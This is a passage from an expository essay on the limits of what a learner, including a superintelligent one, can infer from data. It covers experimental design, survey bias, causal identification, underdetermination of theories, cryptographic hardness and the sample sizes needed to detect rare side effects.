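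A more serious weakness appears when the truth is missing from the learner's list of hypotheses. Suppose researchers assume that a drug's effect changes in a straight line with the dose. The most informative way to estimate the slope is to give half of the patients no drug and the other half the highest dose. If the effect really peaks in the middle and falls back to zero at the highest dose, the two groups will look the same. The researchers will become more and more certain that the drug does nothing, and they will never test the middle doses that would prove them wrong. Choosing doses at random would reveal the peak.

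The usual precaution is to use some experiments to check the assumptions. If the researchers give a fifth of the patients a middle dose, they can detect this kind of curve, but they need 25% more patients to estimate the slope equally well. They could still miss a narrow peak at some other dose. A very capable learner would presumably include curves in its list of hypotheses from the start, but expected information is always calculated from that list, so a high value does not show that the list is adequate.

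### Experiments that reveal causes

Unlike passive data, experiments also let the learner set a variable, as researchers do when they assign a drug at random. In their 2005 paper *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines worked out how many experiments a learner needs to find all the direct causal relations among N variables, such as the activity levels of 1,000 genes.

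Randomising a variable removes the influence of everything that normally affects it, so the experiment shows what the variable influences but not what influences it. If researchers randomise only gene A, and gene B still depends on A whichever other genes they control for, then A directly influences B. If B does not, either B influences A or there is no direct link, and the researchers need a second experiment to tell which. They can randomise only B, or randomise neither gene and see whether the two vary together. If they randomise both genes at once, they learn nothing about a link between them.

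If the researchers can randomise only one gene at a time, 999 experiments are enough for 1,000 genes, and no strategy can guarantee success with fewer. If they can randomise any number together, ten are enough. They give each gene a different code of ten binary digits, then randomise every gene whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, every gene whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Any two codes differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of genes some experiment randomises one and not the other. Every pair also gets its second experiment, provided that no gene has the code 1111111111. That leaves 1,023 codes, enough for 1,000 genes, but 1,024 genes would require an eleventh experiment.

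Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for researchers who can randomise only a few variables at a time. For 1,000 genes, with at most four randomised at once, it gives 499 experiments. They claim that the worst case requires this many, but this seems to be a mistake. By their own criterion for pairs, 400 experiments are enough if no gene is randomised in more than two of them and no two genes are randomised in the same set of experiments. One gene can be randomised in none, 400 in one each, and the other 599 in two each, with no more than four genes in any experiment.

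The figure of ten depends on strong assumptions:

- No two variables have a common cause outside the list.
- There is no feedback, so no variable influences itself by way of others.
- The way in which subjects enter the study does not create associations.
- The researchers can randomise any set of variables, each independently of the others.
- Each experiment reveals exactly which variables are independent, including when others are held constant. In practice this would take unlimited data.
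- No influences cancel one another out so exactly that a real link leaves no association.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for genes. Eberhardt and colleagues note that suppressing a gene is not the same as randomising its activity, and a cell with about 500 altered genes might not survive. The assumption of unlimited data also leaves out the work of collecting enough data. A thousand genes form 499,500 pairs. Even if the researchers already knew the order in which the genes can influence one another, any combination of links would be possible, so the answer would contain up to 499,500 bits. If each cell provides 1,000 yes-or-no readings, they need at least 500 cells in total, even if every reading is perfectly informative.

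Realistic sample sizes are much larger. Suppose a trait depends equally on 500 genes and researchers randomise all of them at once. Each gene then accounts for at most 1/500 of the variation in the trait. A 95% chance of detecting a particular gene's effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 6,500 cells. Testing hundreds of thousands of pairs requires more cells, because a 5% risk per pair would produce thousands of false alarms. The design is efficient because the same cells can be used to test all 500 genes. But going from 999 experiments to ten doesn't reduce the number of observations by nearly as large a factor.

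## Questions that more data of the same kind cannot decide

The sample sizes so far have assumed observations that are right on average, such as random draws from the population in question. Many real data are wrong on average. The error of an estimate then has two parts: sampling error, which comes from the luck of the draw and shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, and bias, which comes from how the data arise and does not shrink. In squared terms,

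mean squared error = bias² + variance,

and only the variance falls as data accumulate. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too high, with a random scatter of 1 kg around that. The mean squared error is 5 after one weighing, 4.01 after a hundred and still slightly more than 4 after a million.

### What a large survey is worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a survey's average when some people answer and others do not:

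error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answer, σ is the standard deviation of opinions, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between answering the survey and holding the opinion. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any survey in which people report their opinions truthfully.

Meng applied it to the American presidential election of 2016. He imagined that all the polls together had reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey that he could compare with the actual vote, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and supporting Donald Trump. In an evenly divided electorate, the error is then

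−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025,

so the polls would show Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. A random sample of only 400 people has a typical error of the same size. The 2.3 million answers are therefore worth about 400 random ones.

A correlation of −0.005 arises if 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer and 1.05% of everyone else does. A pollster who treated the answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, but the true share would be about 76 standard errors from the estimate. In a country ten times as large with the same response rates, the pollster would have 23 million answers, but the estimate would still be only about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400 people.

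A large dataset can make up for bias only if it covers most of the population. Meng compares records that cover 80% of a population with a random survey that approaches 1% of it and gets answers from 60% of the people it approaches. The records are more accurate unless the correlation between being included and the value being measured is more than about 26 times as large for the records as for the survey. With records on half of all eligible American voters, or 115 million people, a correlation of 0.05 would make an estimate only as accurate as one from 400 random answers.

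Nobody can work out ρ from the survey alone, because everyone in it answered. Meng could estimate it only because an election later showed how people actually voted. A more capable analyst would have the same problem, but a learner that can collect new data can avoid it by choosing a few hundred people at random and making sure that nearly all of them answer.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Large surveys can rarely be checked against official counts, but surveys of COVID-19 vaccination could be in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys' estimates of how many American adults had received a first dose with the count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By May, a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week, run by the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, overestimated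 the share of adults vaccinated by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers per round overestimated it by 14 points. A poll by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 answers per round was off by about 4 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the estimate from the 250,000 weekly Facebook answers was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

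Part of the Facebook survey's error arose because it included too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. The Census Bureau corrected its survey results for education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. The small poll did better because of careful recruitment, which included giving internet access to people who had none. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure.

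The CDC's counts may have been wrong too. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, puts the Facebook survey's error at between 14 and 20 points if the counts were off by 5%. Gelman also questions the claim by Bradley and colleagues that a larger sample compounds the bias. He is right that the bias persists but does not grow. However, a larger sample narrows the reported margin of error, which makes a wrong figure look more trustworthy.

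The people who ran the Facebook survey accepted that it overestimated vaccination but denied that it was nearly worthless. They had designed it to detect changes and compare places, and a bias that is the same everywhere cancels out of a comparison. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, calculated that on 27 March the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have. By the summer, it was equivalent to a random sample of 15,000 to 20,000.

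This answer works well for rankings but less well for changes over time. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising in the spring, and that from late July it showed no further increase while the official count kept rising. The bias changed, and no one could have detected the change from the survey responses alone.

### A table that fits a helpful drug and a harmful one

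Random selection removes the bias in a survey, but some questions cannot be answered even with a perfect sample of unlimited size. Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* how the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated this problem from that of limited sample size in 1949. Koopmans imagined a researcher who knows the exact probability of every possible observation, which no finite sample can provide. Even this researcher could determine only some quantities, which are called identifiable.

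Suppose hospital records cover 1,000 patients who took a drug and 1,000 who did not, and 500 in each group recovered. The records do not include how ill each patient was. The table gives two ways these figures could have arisen.

| Patients | Recovered if the drug helps | Recovered if the drug harms |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill, took the drug | 180 of 200 | 480 of 800 |
| Severely ill, took the drug | 320 of 800 | 20 of 200 |
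| **All who took the drug** | **500 of 1,000** | **500 of 1,000** |
| Mildly ill, did not take it | 480 of 800 | 180 of 200 |
| Severely ill, did not take it | 20 of 200 | 320 of 800 |
| **All who did not take it** | **500 of 1,000** | **500 of 1,000** |

In the first case, the drug raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points for mild and severe patients alike, but doctors give it mostly to the severely ill. In the second, the drug lowers the chance by 30 points, and doctors give it mostly to the mildly ill. Severity is a confounder, meaning it influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. The hospital could not learn which case is true from any number of such records.

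Researchers can settle whether the drug helps or harms by assigning patients to treatment at random, so that about half of each group is severely ill. If the drug helps, 65% of the treated patients and 35% of the untreated patients recover. If it harms, the percentages are reversed. With 100 patients per group, the standard error of the difference in recovery rates is less than 7 points, while the two cases are 60 points apart. Recording severity would also reveal the answer here, but some other unrecorded difference between the groups might still mislead the researchers. Random assignment balances the groups, on average, even for differences that nobody has thought of.

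The example is typical, because for almost all causal models, observation alone does not determine what interventions would do. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved this in 2022, as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports. Assumptions can exclude such models. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* states that observational data are enough to find every causal link if there are no hidden common causes, all influences are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. No statistical test can verify assumptions this strong, so a learner that has only existing records must take them on trust. A learner that can run experiments often does not need them.

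### Ranges instead of single answers

Data that do not determine a quantity may still limit it to a range, which economists call partial identification. Suppose a pollster asks a random sample of people a yes-or-no question, 20% do not answer, and 60% of those who do answer say yes. Then 48% of the whole sample said yes. The true share is 48% if everyone who did not answer would have said no, and 68% if they would all have said yes. With 1,000 people, sampling error adds about three points at either end. With a million, the pollster knows both ends almost exactly, but the range is still 20 points wide. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) confirms that no narrower range is justified without further information.

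Many researchers assume that people who did not answer resemble those who did, which gives exactly 60%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible in surveys. He proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", by which stronger assumptions lead to more precise but less believable conclusions.

Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which studies an HIV survey in Malawi, uses the reasons results are missing. People who refuse may differ from those who take part, while people who have moved away may be much like participants. If half of the pollster's missing 20% were away and resembled those who answered, the range would shrink to between 54% and 64%.

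The same reasoning applies to the drug. Nobody knows how the 1,000 untreated patients would have fared with it, so if all 2,000 had taken it, the recovery rate could have been anywhere from 25% to 75%. The range is the same if none had taken it. The drug's effect could therefore be anything from −50 to +50 percentage points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the general formula for this range of effects, which is always as wide as the range of possible outcomes. It always includes zero, so without assumptions the records can never show whether a drug helps or harms.

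The researchers can narrow the possibilities with one modest assumption, that doctors gave the drug to patients whose prospects were no better than the others', with or without it. The untreated patients would then have done at least as well on the drug as the treated patients did, so recovery with the drug is between 50% and 75%. By the same argument, recovery without it is between 25% and 50%. The effect is therefore between 0 and +50 points, which rules out the harmful drug in the table.

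Some statisticians find such ranges too wide to be useful. Manski replies that reporting a wide range is honest, and that people can act on it without pretending to know more. He recommends choosing the action that, in the worst case, falls least short of the best choice. If a drug's effect is between −10 and +50 points, giving it to everyone could fall as much as 10 points short, and giving it to nobody could fall as much as 50 points short.

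### What a randomised trial leaves open

In a perfect trial of the helpful drug, 65% of patients recover with it and 35% without it. These rates don't show how many patients the drug harms. It may harm nobody, if 30% of patients recover only with the drug and the rest fare the same either way. But it could also harm 35% of patients, if they recover only without the drug and the other 65% recover only with it. Both possibilities give the same trial results, however large the trial.

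The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes questions about what people see, what would happen if they acted, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) illustrates the last kind with a patient who asks whether the aspirin stopped a headache. Trials cannot answer this directly because nobody can both give a person a treatment and withhold it from the same person, as Shpitser and Pearl point out in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012).

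A learner that can run any experiment can narrow this gap. It might find a blood test that separates the patients who need the drug from those it harms. A trial in the first group would then show 100% recovery with the drug and none without it. For a recurring complaint such as headaches, researchers can compare occasions when a patient takes the drug with occasions when the same patient does not, if they assume that the occasions are otherwise alike. But if chance plays a real part in recovery, there may be no test that separates the groups, and what would have happened to a particular patient under the other treatment may remain unknown.

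### When the population changes

A rule learned in one setting has no guarantee in another unless something stays the same. The helpful drug led to 65% recovery in a hospital where half of the patients were severely ill. Suppose that 90% are severely ill in a second hospital. If the recovery rates for mild and severe patients carry over, the second hospital should expect

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40% = 45%

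of its patients to recover with the drug, and 15% without it. The overall recovery rates have changed, but the drug's effect is still 30 points. If the severe cases in the second hospital have a different infection, even this prediction may fail, and more patients from the first hospital would not show that.

Suppose a rule makes errors in 1% of the cases it was learned from. In a new setting, 90% of the cases are like the old ones and 10% are of a kind that was not in the original data. The rule's error rate there could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. More examples from the old setting could reduce the 0.9 points, but not the 10 points of uncertainty about the new kind of case.

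*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) describes clinical models that do well on patients similar to those in their original data but perform worse when the severity of illness shifts. The measures of reliability cannot reveal this problem in advance, because they are also calculated from data on the old population.

A learner that can go to the new setting can test its rule there. It can often detect earlier that the rule may fail by comparing the mix of patients in the two settings, without waiting to see who recovers. But no learner can sample the future, so every forecast relies on something staying fixed, as Hume pointed out.

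### Assigning blame for a failed prediction

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work and that nothing else is interfering. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this argument to all knowledge, claiming that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Manski notes that economists consider the need for assumptions so obvious that they rarely discuss it.

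Astronomers have faced this choice about Newton's theory twice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet called Vulcan, but nobody found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

Logic alone does not determine which belief to give up, but probabilities often do. Suppose a learner gives a theory a probability of 50% and the auxiliary assumptions, independently, 99%, and that the prediction's failure is impossible if both are true and equally likely in every other case. After the failure, the theory's probability falls to about 1%, while that of the assumptions falls only to 98%. Someone less sure of the instruments would be more inclined to attribute the failure to them. A learner that can run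 further experiments can also test the assumptions separately, for instance by checking one instrument against another or searching for the missing planet. Each check relies on other assumptions, but these need not be the ones in doubt.

### Theories that fit the same observations

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when the evidence fits a rival theory equally well. Often this is true only of the evidence so far, and a new kind of observation can decide between the rivals, as with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. Manski quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that many more hypotheses probably fit the evidence, but human minds are "unfitted to conceive" them. A more capable learner might conceive of some of them and so have more rivals to eliminate, though it might also think of better experiments for eliminating them.

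Theories that agree on every *possible* observation are a more serious obstacle. In Newton's mechanics, a universe at rest and one moving steadily in a straight line look the same from within. The usual modern candidates are interpretations of quantum mechanics. In David Bohm's, particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. In Hugh Everett's, every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. The standard forms of these two interpretations predict the same experimental results.

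Raye argues in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that a superintelligence could list rival theories that make the same predictions more completely than people can, but could not use evidence to choose among them. He includes theories in which the quantum wave collapses by itself, which seems to be a mistake. The best-known of these, published by GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber in 1986, predicts that matter warms very slightly and that large objects cannot show quantum interference indefinitely. Physicists have looked for such effects and ruled out some versions of collapse.

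In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked the general argument. They argued first that nobody can be sure two theories will agree on all possible observations, because new instruments extend what people can observe and new auxiliary assumptions give old theories new consequences. For example, Newton's mechanics gave no way to detect steady motion through space, but nineteenth-century theories of light suggested one, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley used it to look for the Earth's motion. They did not find it, but physicists could now investigate the question by experiment.

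Laudan and Leplin's second argument is that evidence can support a hypothesis that does not predict it. Suppose two hypotheses about the inside of a distant star imply the same starlight, but only one follows from a nuclear theory that laboratory experiments support. Those experiments then favour that hypothesis, although neither hypothesis predicts their results. This is a good reply when the rival hypotheses are narrow. It helps much less in choosing between Bohm's and Everett's versions of quantum mechanics, since the evidence for quantum mechanics in general supports both.

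Another response, popularized by the logical positivists in the 1920s and 1930s, is that a question with no observable consequences is not empirical. On this view, a learner that could not choose between Bohm and Everett could still have settled every empirical question. That protects the claim that a learner could settle all empirical questions, but only by narrowing it. Many physicists and philosophers think it is a factual question whether other branches of the world exist. The history of steady motion also shows that a question that seems to have no observable consequences may acquire some later.

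Questions about the lost past were clearly empirical once. Anyone in the room could have seen what Socrates ate on his thirtieth birthday. Raye points out that most traces of past events have disappeared, and no present experiment can repeat that meal. A learner that knew Athenian food thoroughly could make a good estimate of how likely he was to have eaten bread and olives, but if no trace of the meal survives, it could never improve that estimate.

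## When the data suffice but the computing does not

A learner can have all the evidence it needs to work out what an encrypted message says and still be unable to do so, because decrypting it takes more computing than anyone has. This differs from trying to learn about a past event that left no surviving trace, where the evidence itself is missing.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's internet traffic, turns each block of 128 bits into another block of 128 bits. The result depends on a secret key, which in the version called AES-128 also has 128 bits. Suppose that a learner has some blocks of the original text along with their encrypted forms, and wants the key. By a formula in Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1997), *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, the expected number of wrong keys that fit t such pairs is about

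2^(k − tn),

where k is the length of the key and n the length of a block. For AES-128 this is about one wrong key after one pair and 3 × 10⁻³⁹ after two. Two pairs, or 64 bytes of data, therefore almost certainly determine the key.

The learner can easily check a key by encrypting the two known blocks and comparing the results. But there are 2¹²⁸ keys, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ per second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 11,000 years, and the owner could defeat it by switching to 256-bit keys.

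These figures assume that there is no much faster method. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) gave the first attack on all of AES-128 that is faster than trying every key, but it still takes 2¹²⁶·¹ operations, about a quarter of the work of trying them all. *Bicliques with Minimal Data and Time Complexity for AES* (Bogdanov, Chang and colleagues, 2014) reports that the fastest attack needing only two known pairs takes 2¹²⁶·⁶⁷. A large quantum computer could in theory find the key in about 2⁶⁴ steps, but nobody has built one. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers cannot break AES quickly. Cryptographers trust it because capable people have tried to break it since the 1990s and failed.

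### Predicting without the key

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, some functions with a secret key let a learner neither find the key efficiently nor predict the outputs without it. These pseudorandom functions are quick to compute with the key. Without it, no efficient method can tell such a function from a table of coin flips, even if the method can choose which inputs to try.

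Suppose a learner can enter any 128-bit number into a sealed box, which encrypts it with a hidden AES key and lights a lamp if the first bit of the result is 1. There are only 2¹²⁸ possible rules, so by the formula for finite classes, about 9,300 random examples are enough for 1% error with 99% reliability if computing is unlimited. But if AES behaves like a pseudorandom function, as cryptographers believe, a learner with a realistic amount of computing could choose a million inputs, see the lamp's response to each, and still predict its response to a new input no better than a coin flip. A method that did noticeably better could distinguish the box from coin flips, which no method can predict. Choosing the inputs therefore doesn't help here, although it greatly reduced the number of tests needed to find a threshold.

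In 1994 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant published similar results for more ordinary rules, including logical formulas and neural networks with only a few layers. If certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, are hard, as they assumed, then no efficient method can learn every rule of these kinds, although it may well learn the ones that come up in practice.

### Switches and an unreliable lamp

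Even a very simple rule can be hard to find when the data contain errors. Suppose that somebody has secretly wired a lamp to some of the switches on a wall, so that it is on exactly when an odd number of the wired switches are up. This kind of rule is called a parity. A learner facing three switches has these records:

- With switches 1 and 2 up, the lamp is on.
- With switches 2 and 3 up, the lamp is off.
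- With all three up, the lamp is on.

The first and last records differ only in switch 3, and the lamp is the same in both, so switch 3 is not wired. The second record then shows that switch 2 is not wired either, and the first shows that switch 1 is. Gaussian elimination does this systematically. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), the method's running time grows with the number of records times the square of the number of unknowns. For 1,000 switches, it needs slightly more than 1,000 random records and about a billion simple steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

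Now suppose the lamp is wrong in 10% of the records, at random. This is learning parity with noise, which *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines for any error rate below one half. Each record still gives at most 0.53 bits about the wiring, so the learner needs at least 1,900 records for 1,000 switches. A set of 2,500 is enough. The true wiring agrees with about 90% of them, and almost certainly no other wiring comes close. The number of records needed grows only in proportion to the number of switches.

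But elimination no longer works, because it combines records and the errors accumulate. A combination of k records is wrong with probability

(1 − 0.8ᵏ) / 2,

which is 18% for two records and 45% for ten. With 1,000 switches, elimination combines hundreds of records at a time, and the results are practically coin flips. The learner could instead check every possible wiring against the data, but there are 10³⁰¹ of them. It could also pick 1,000 records and hope that none is wrong, but the chance of that is about one in 6 × 10⁴⁵.

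The best-known faster method, published by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman in 2003, needs far more records. With enough of them, the learner can find pairs that agree on a whole block of switches and combine each pair to remove that block at once. It therefore combines fewer records in total, so errors accumulate less. But for 1,000 switches, this would still take very roughly 10³⁸ records. Nobody knows a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of switches. Many researchers assume that none exists, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses this assumption to prove that another learning problem is hard.

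The difficulty depends on the errors having no pattern. Suppose the records come in pairs and the lamp is never wrong in both records of a pair, though it is still wrong 10% of the time overall. Each pair then gives an exact equation that contains products of two unknowns. A learner that notices this pattern can treat every such product as a new unknown and use elimination again, with about 500,000 unknowns. That takes a few million pairs and about 10¹⁸ steps, which the machine that tried AES keys could do in about a second. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) gives polynomial bounds for methods of this type, as long as the pattern in the errors stays equally simple.

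### Trading data for computing

A statistical-computational gap is a range of sample sizes at which the data determine the answer but no efficient method can extract it. Sometimes more data closes the gap. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a case from a puzzle with n yes-or-no unknowns, much like a giant sudoku. Each informative example shows the learner the whole puzzle and one digit of its solution. The solution is encoded redundantly, so most of the digits are enough to reconstruct the rest.

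One informative example is enough in principle, because the learner then knows the puzzle and can try all 2ⁿ ways of filling in its n unknowns. With a number of examples proportional to n, it has seen most of the solution and needs very little computation. For 1,000 unknowns, the learner needs either one example and up to 10³⁰¹ attempts, or a few thousand examples and almost no computation. Blanc and colleagues prove that if solving such puzzles takes exponential time, as most computer scientists believe, a learner with fewer than a certain fraction of n examples also needs exponential time.

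The example is artificial, since the extra data simply supply the answer piece by piece. It proves that a gap can be very large, but not that large gaps are common in science. Earlier results of this kind needed cryptographic assumptions, while this one needs only an assumption about the hardest puzzles. Some such assumption is unavoidable. Blanc and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Leonard Pitt and Valiant which implies that if every puzzle with easily checked solutions were also easy to solve, almost all commonly studied hypothesis classes could be learned quickly from about as few examples as their VC dimension allows.

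### When a hard problem turns out to be easier

AI systems have recently weakened some of these assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours with little human guidance. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the estimated work from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, but the larger versions remain impractical to attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack needed only a more thorough use of known tools, not fundamentally new mathematics.

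In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies' unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish the methods. They said the weaknesses had always existed and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. A week earlier, NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) had described a less practical result, an attack on a type of encryption based on lattices. The attack surprised a researcher who reviewed it, but it would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

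The same AI model also sped up an attack on AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800, but only for a version with 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling. The faster attack still takes 2⁸⁹ operations and requires the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks chosen by the attacker. At 10¹⁸ blocks per second, collecting those data would take more than a million years.

Green expects this difference to last. Designers of ciphers like AES make them messy on purpose, whereas public-key systems, which let strangers communicate securely, need tidy mathematical structures that may contain undiscovered shortcuts. Intelligence can therefore help much more than computing speed when a problem has hidden structure, and the laws of physics have a great deal of structure.

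### Could three frames be enough and still be useless?

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that a superintelligence would not find the law of gravity from three frames of Yudkowsky's falling apple, even if the frames contained enough information to identify it, which the author doubts. The data set a "maximum inference", but a mind can work out far less than that in a reasonable time. On this view, a mind that starts with no knowledge has to build its concepts one after another, as a child learns to multiply before learning about exponents. A mind can skip steps only by reusing what it already knows.

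The essay's main analogy is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It claims that an exact solution for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. That is true of checking every route, but not of better methods. By 2006, mathematicians had found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. Some maps may be intractable even for the best methods, but those methods can often solve the maps people want solved.

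The author concedes that the analogy is loose. Nobody has defined "discover gravity" precisely enough to measure how hard it is, and the author adds in a footnote that the work might grow only in proportion to the data, though probably with a large constant factor. The argument therefore shows that discovery takes some minimum number of steps, but gives no evidence that this number is large for a fast machine. One commenter accepts that there are limits but expects them to be far above human performance. The commenter's example is multiplication, where speed is also limited, yet a ZX81, a home computer from 1981, would beat all of humanity.

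Another commenter objects that approximate solutions are often good enough. The author replies that no single shortcut is likely to work for every problem, so the learner still has to work out which one to use. A third commenter brings up AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. It did so without computing perfect play, which the rules of Go fully determine but nobody can compute. The author answers that millions of practice games are a lot of processing. That is true, but AlphaZero needed only hours or days to play them, so a lot of processing doesn't always take a long time.

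### Laws that nobody designed to hide

The search for a cipher's key is hard mainly because a nearly correct key is no better than a random one. Changing one bit of an AES key changes about half of the output bits, so the learner cannot tell when it is getting closer. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries. Scientists often get this kind of partial feedback from nature. Circular orbits predict the planets' positions fairly well, ellipses do better, and Newton's theory does better still, so astronomers could improve their theories step by step.

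People have also found important laws with very little computing. In 1618 Johannes Kepler, working by hand, discovered how the length of a planet's year depends on its distance from the Sun. Suppose a learner guesses that the year is the distance raised to one of the 63 powers p/q with p and q no greater than 10. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year is 1.881 times as long. The power 3/2 gives 1.881, and the next best, 10/7, gives 1.826, which is 3% off, so one planet is enough to pick out the law. Choosing the right two quantities and measuring them was much harder, and for that Kepler depended on Copernicus's model and Tycho Brahe's observations. That dependence supports the essay's point about accumulated knowledge, but the example also suggests that the final search can be short.

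The history of science is a biased sample, however, because the known laws are the ones people were able to find. There may be others with no halfway stages, and nobody would know about them. Still, the cryptographic results give little reason to think that the basic laws of physics are among them. They prove that some short rules are infeasible to find, but people constructed all the known examples, either to be infeasible to find or to prove a theorem.

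Computing is a more serious limit when the learner knows the laws and wants to work out their consequences. In quantum mechanics, describing 300 particles exactly, each with two possible states, generally takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, again more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists have good approximations for many materials, but where these fail, making the material and measuring it can be the only practical way to learn how it behaves.

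Such problems can also be much easier than the worst case, as protein folding shows. A protein's sequence of building blocks largely determines its folded shape, and theorists have proved that finding the best fold is intractable in general, even in simplified models. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second, because evolution favoured sequences that fold reliably. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of many proteins from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over decades, so data took the place of computing. According to TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?*, an opinion piece by the chairman of an encryption company, DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis has suggested that AI on ordinary computers may solve most problems once thought to need quantum computers. AlphaFold is good evidence that this is possible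 for some natural problems, but not for ciphers, because their designers reject any that are easy to break.

In society, people hide information on purpose, so the cryptographic limits apply directly. The content of an intercepted message is an empirical question, and the data may completely determine the answer. But if AES is as strong as it seems, no amount of intelligence will recover the message from the encrypted text alone. A capable learner would probably look for a different kind of observation, such as a copy of the key on the owner's laptop, which would make 10¹³ years of computing unnecessary.

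## Experiments that take time

A learner with unlimited computing power may still have to wait for its observations. How long it waits depends on how many it needs and whether it can make them all at once.

### Rare events and small differences

Suppose that researchers want to show that a new drug hardly ever damages the liver. If it does so in a fraction p of patients, the chance that n independent patients all escape damage is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance is 5% when pn is 3. Researchers who treat n patients and see no damage can therefore say with 95% confidence that

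p ≤ 3/n.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases does not show that a drug causes none. Showing that the risk is below one in a million takes 3 million patients with no cases, or about 4.7 million if one case appears.

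*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* projected that recruiting 1,250 users of a painkiller would take two years. If none of them had liver trouble, the risk would be below 2.4 per 1,000. At that pace, reaching 3 million patients would take 4,800 years. But many patients can be treated at the same time. In early 2021, millions of people received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine within weeks, and doctors soon found a clotting disorder that affected roughly one in 100,000, which trials with tens of thousands of people had been too small to reveal.

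Small changes in the rate of a common event also take many people to detect. Suppose that a treatment cuts yearly deaths from 1.0% to 0.9%. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided 5% test, researchers need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.010 × 0.990 + 0.009 × 0.991) / (0.010 − 0.009)² ≈ 148,000

people in each group, followed for a year. The 0.84 is the extra number of standard errors that gives the 80% chance. If the researchers follow people for ten years, about ten times as many die, and 15,400 per group are enough. If the treatment halves the death rate instead, one year with 4,700 per group is enough.

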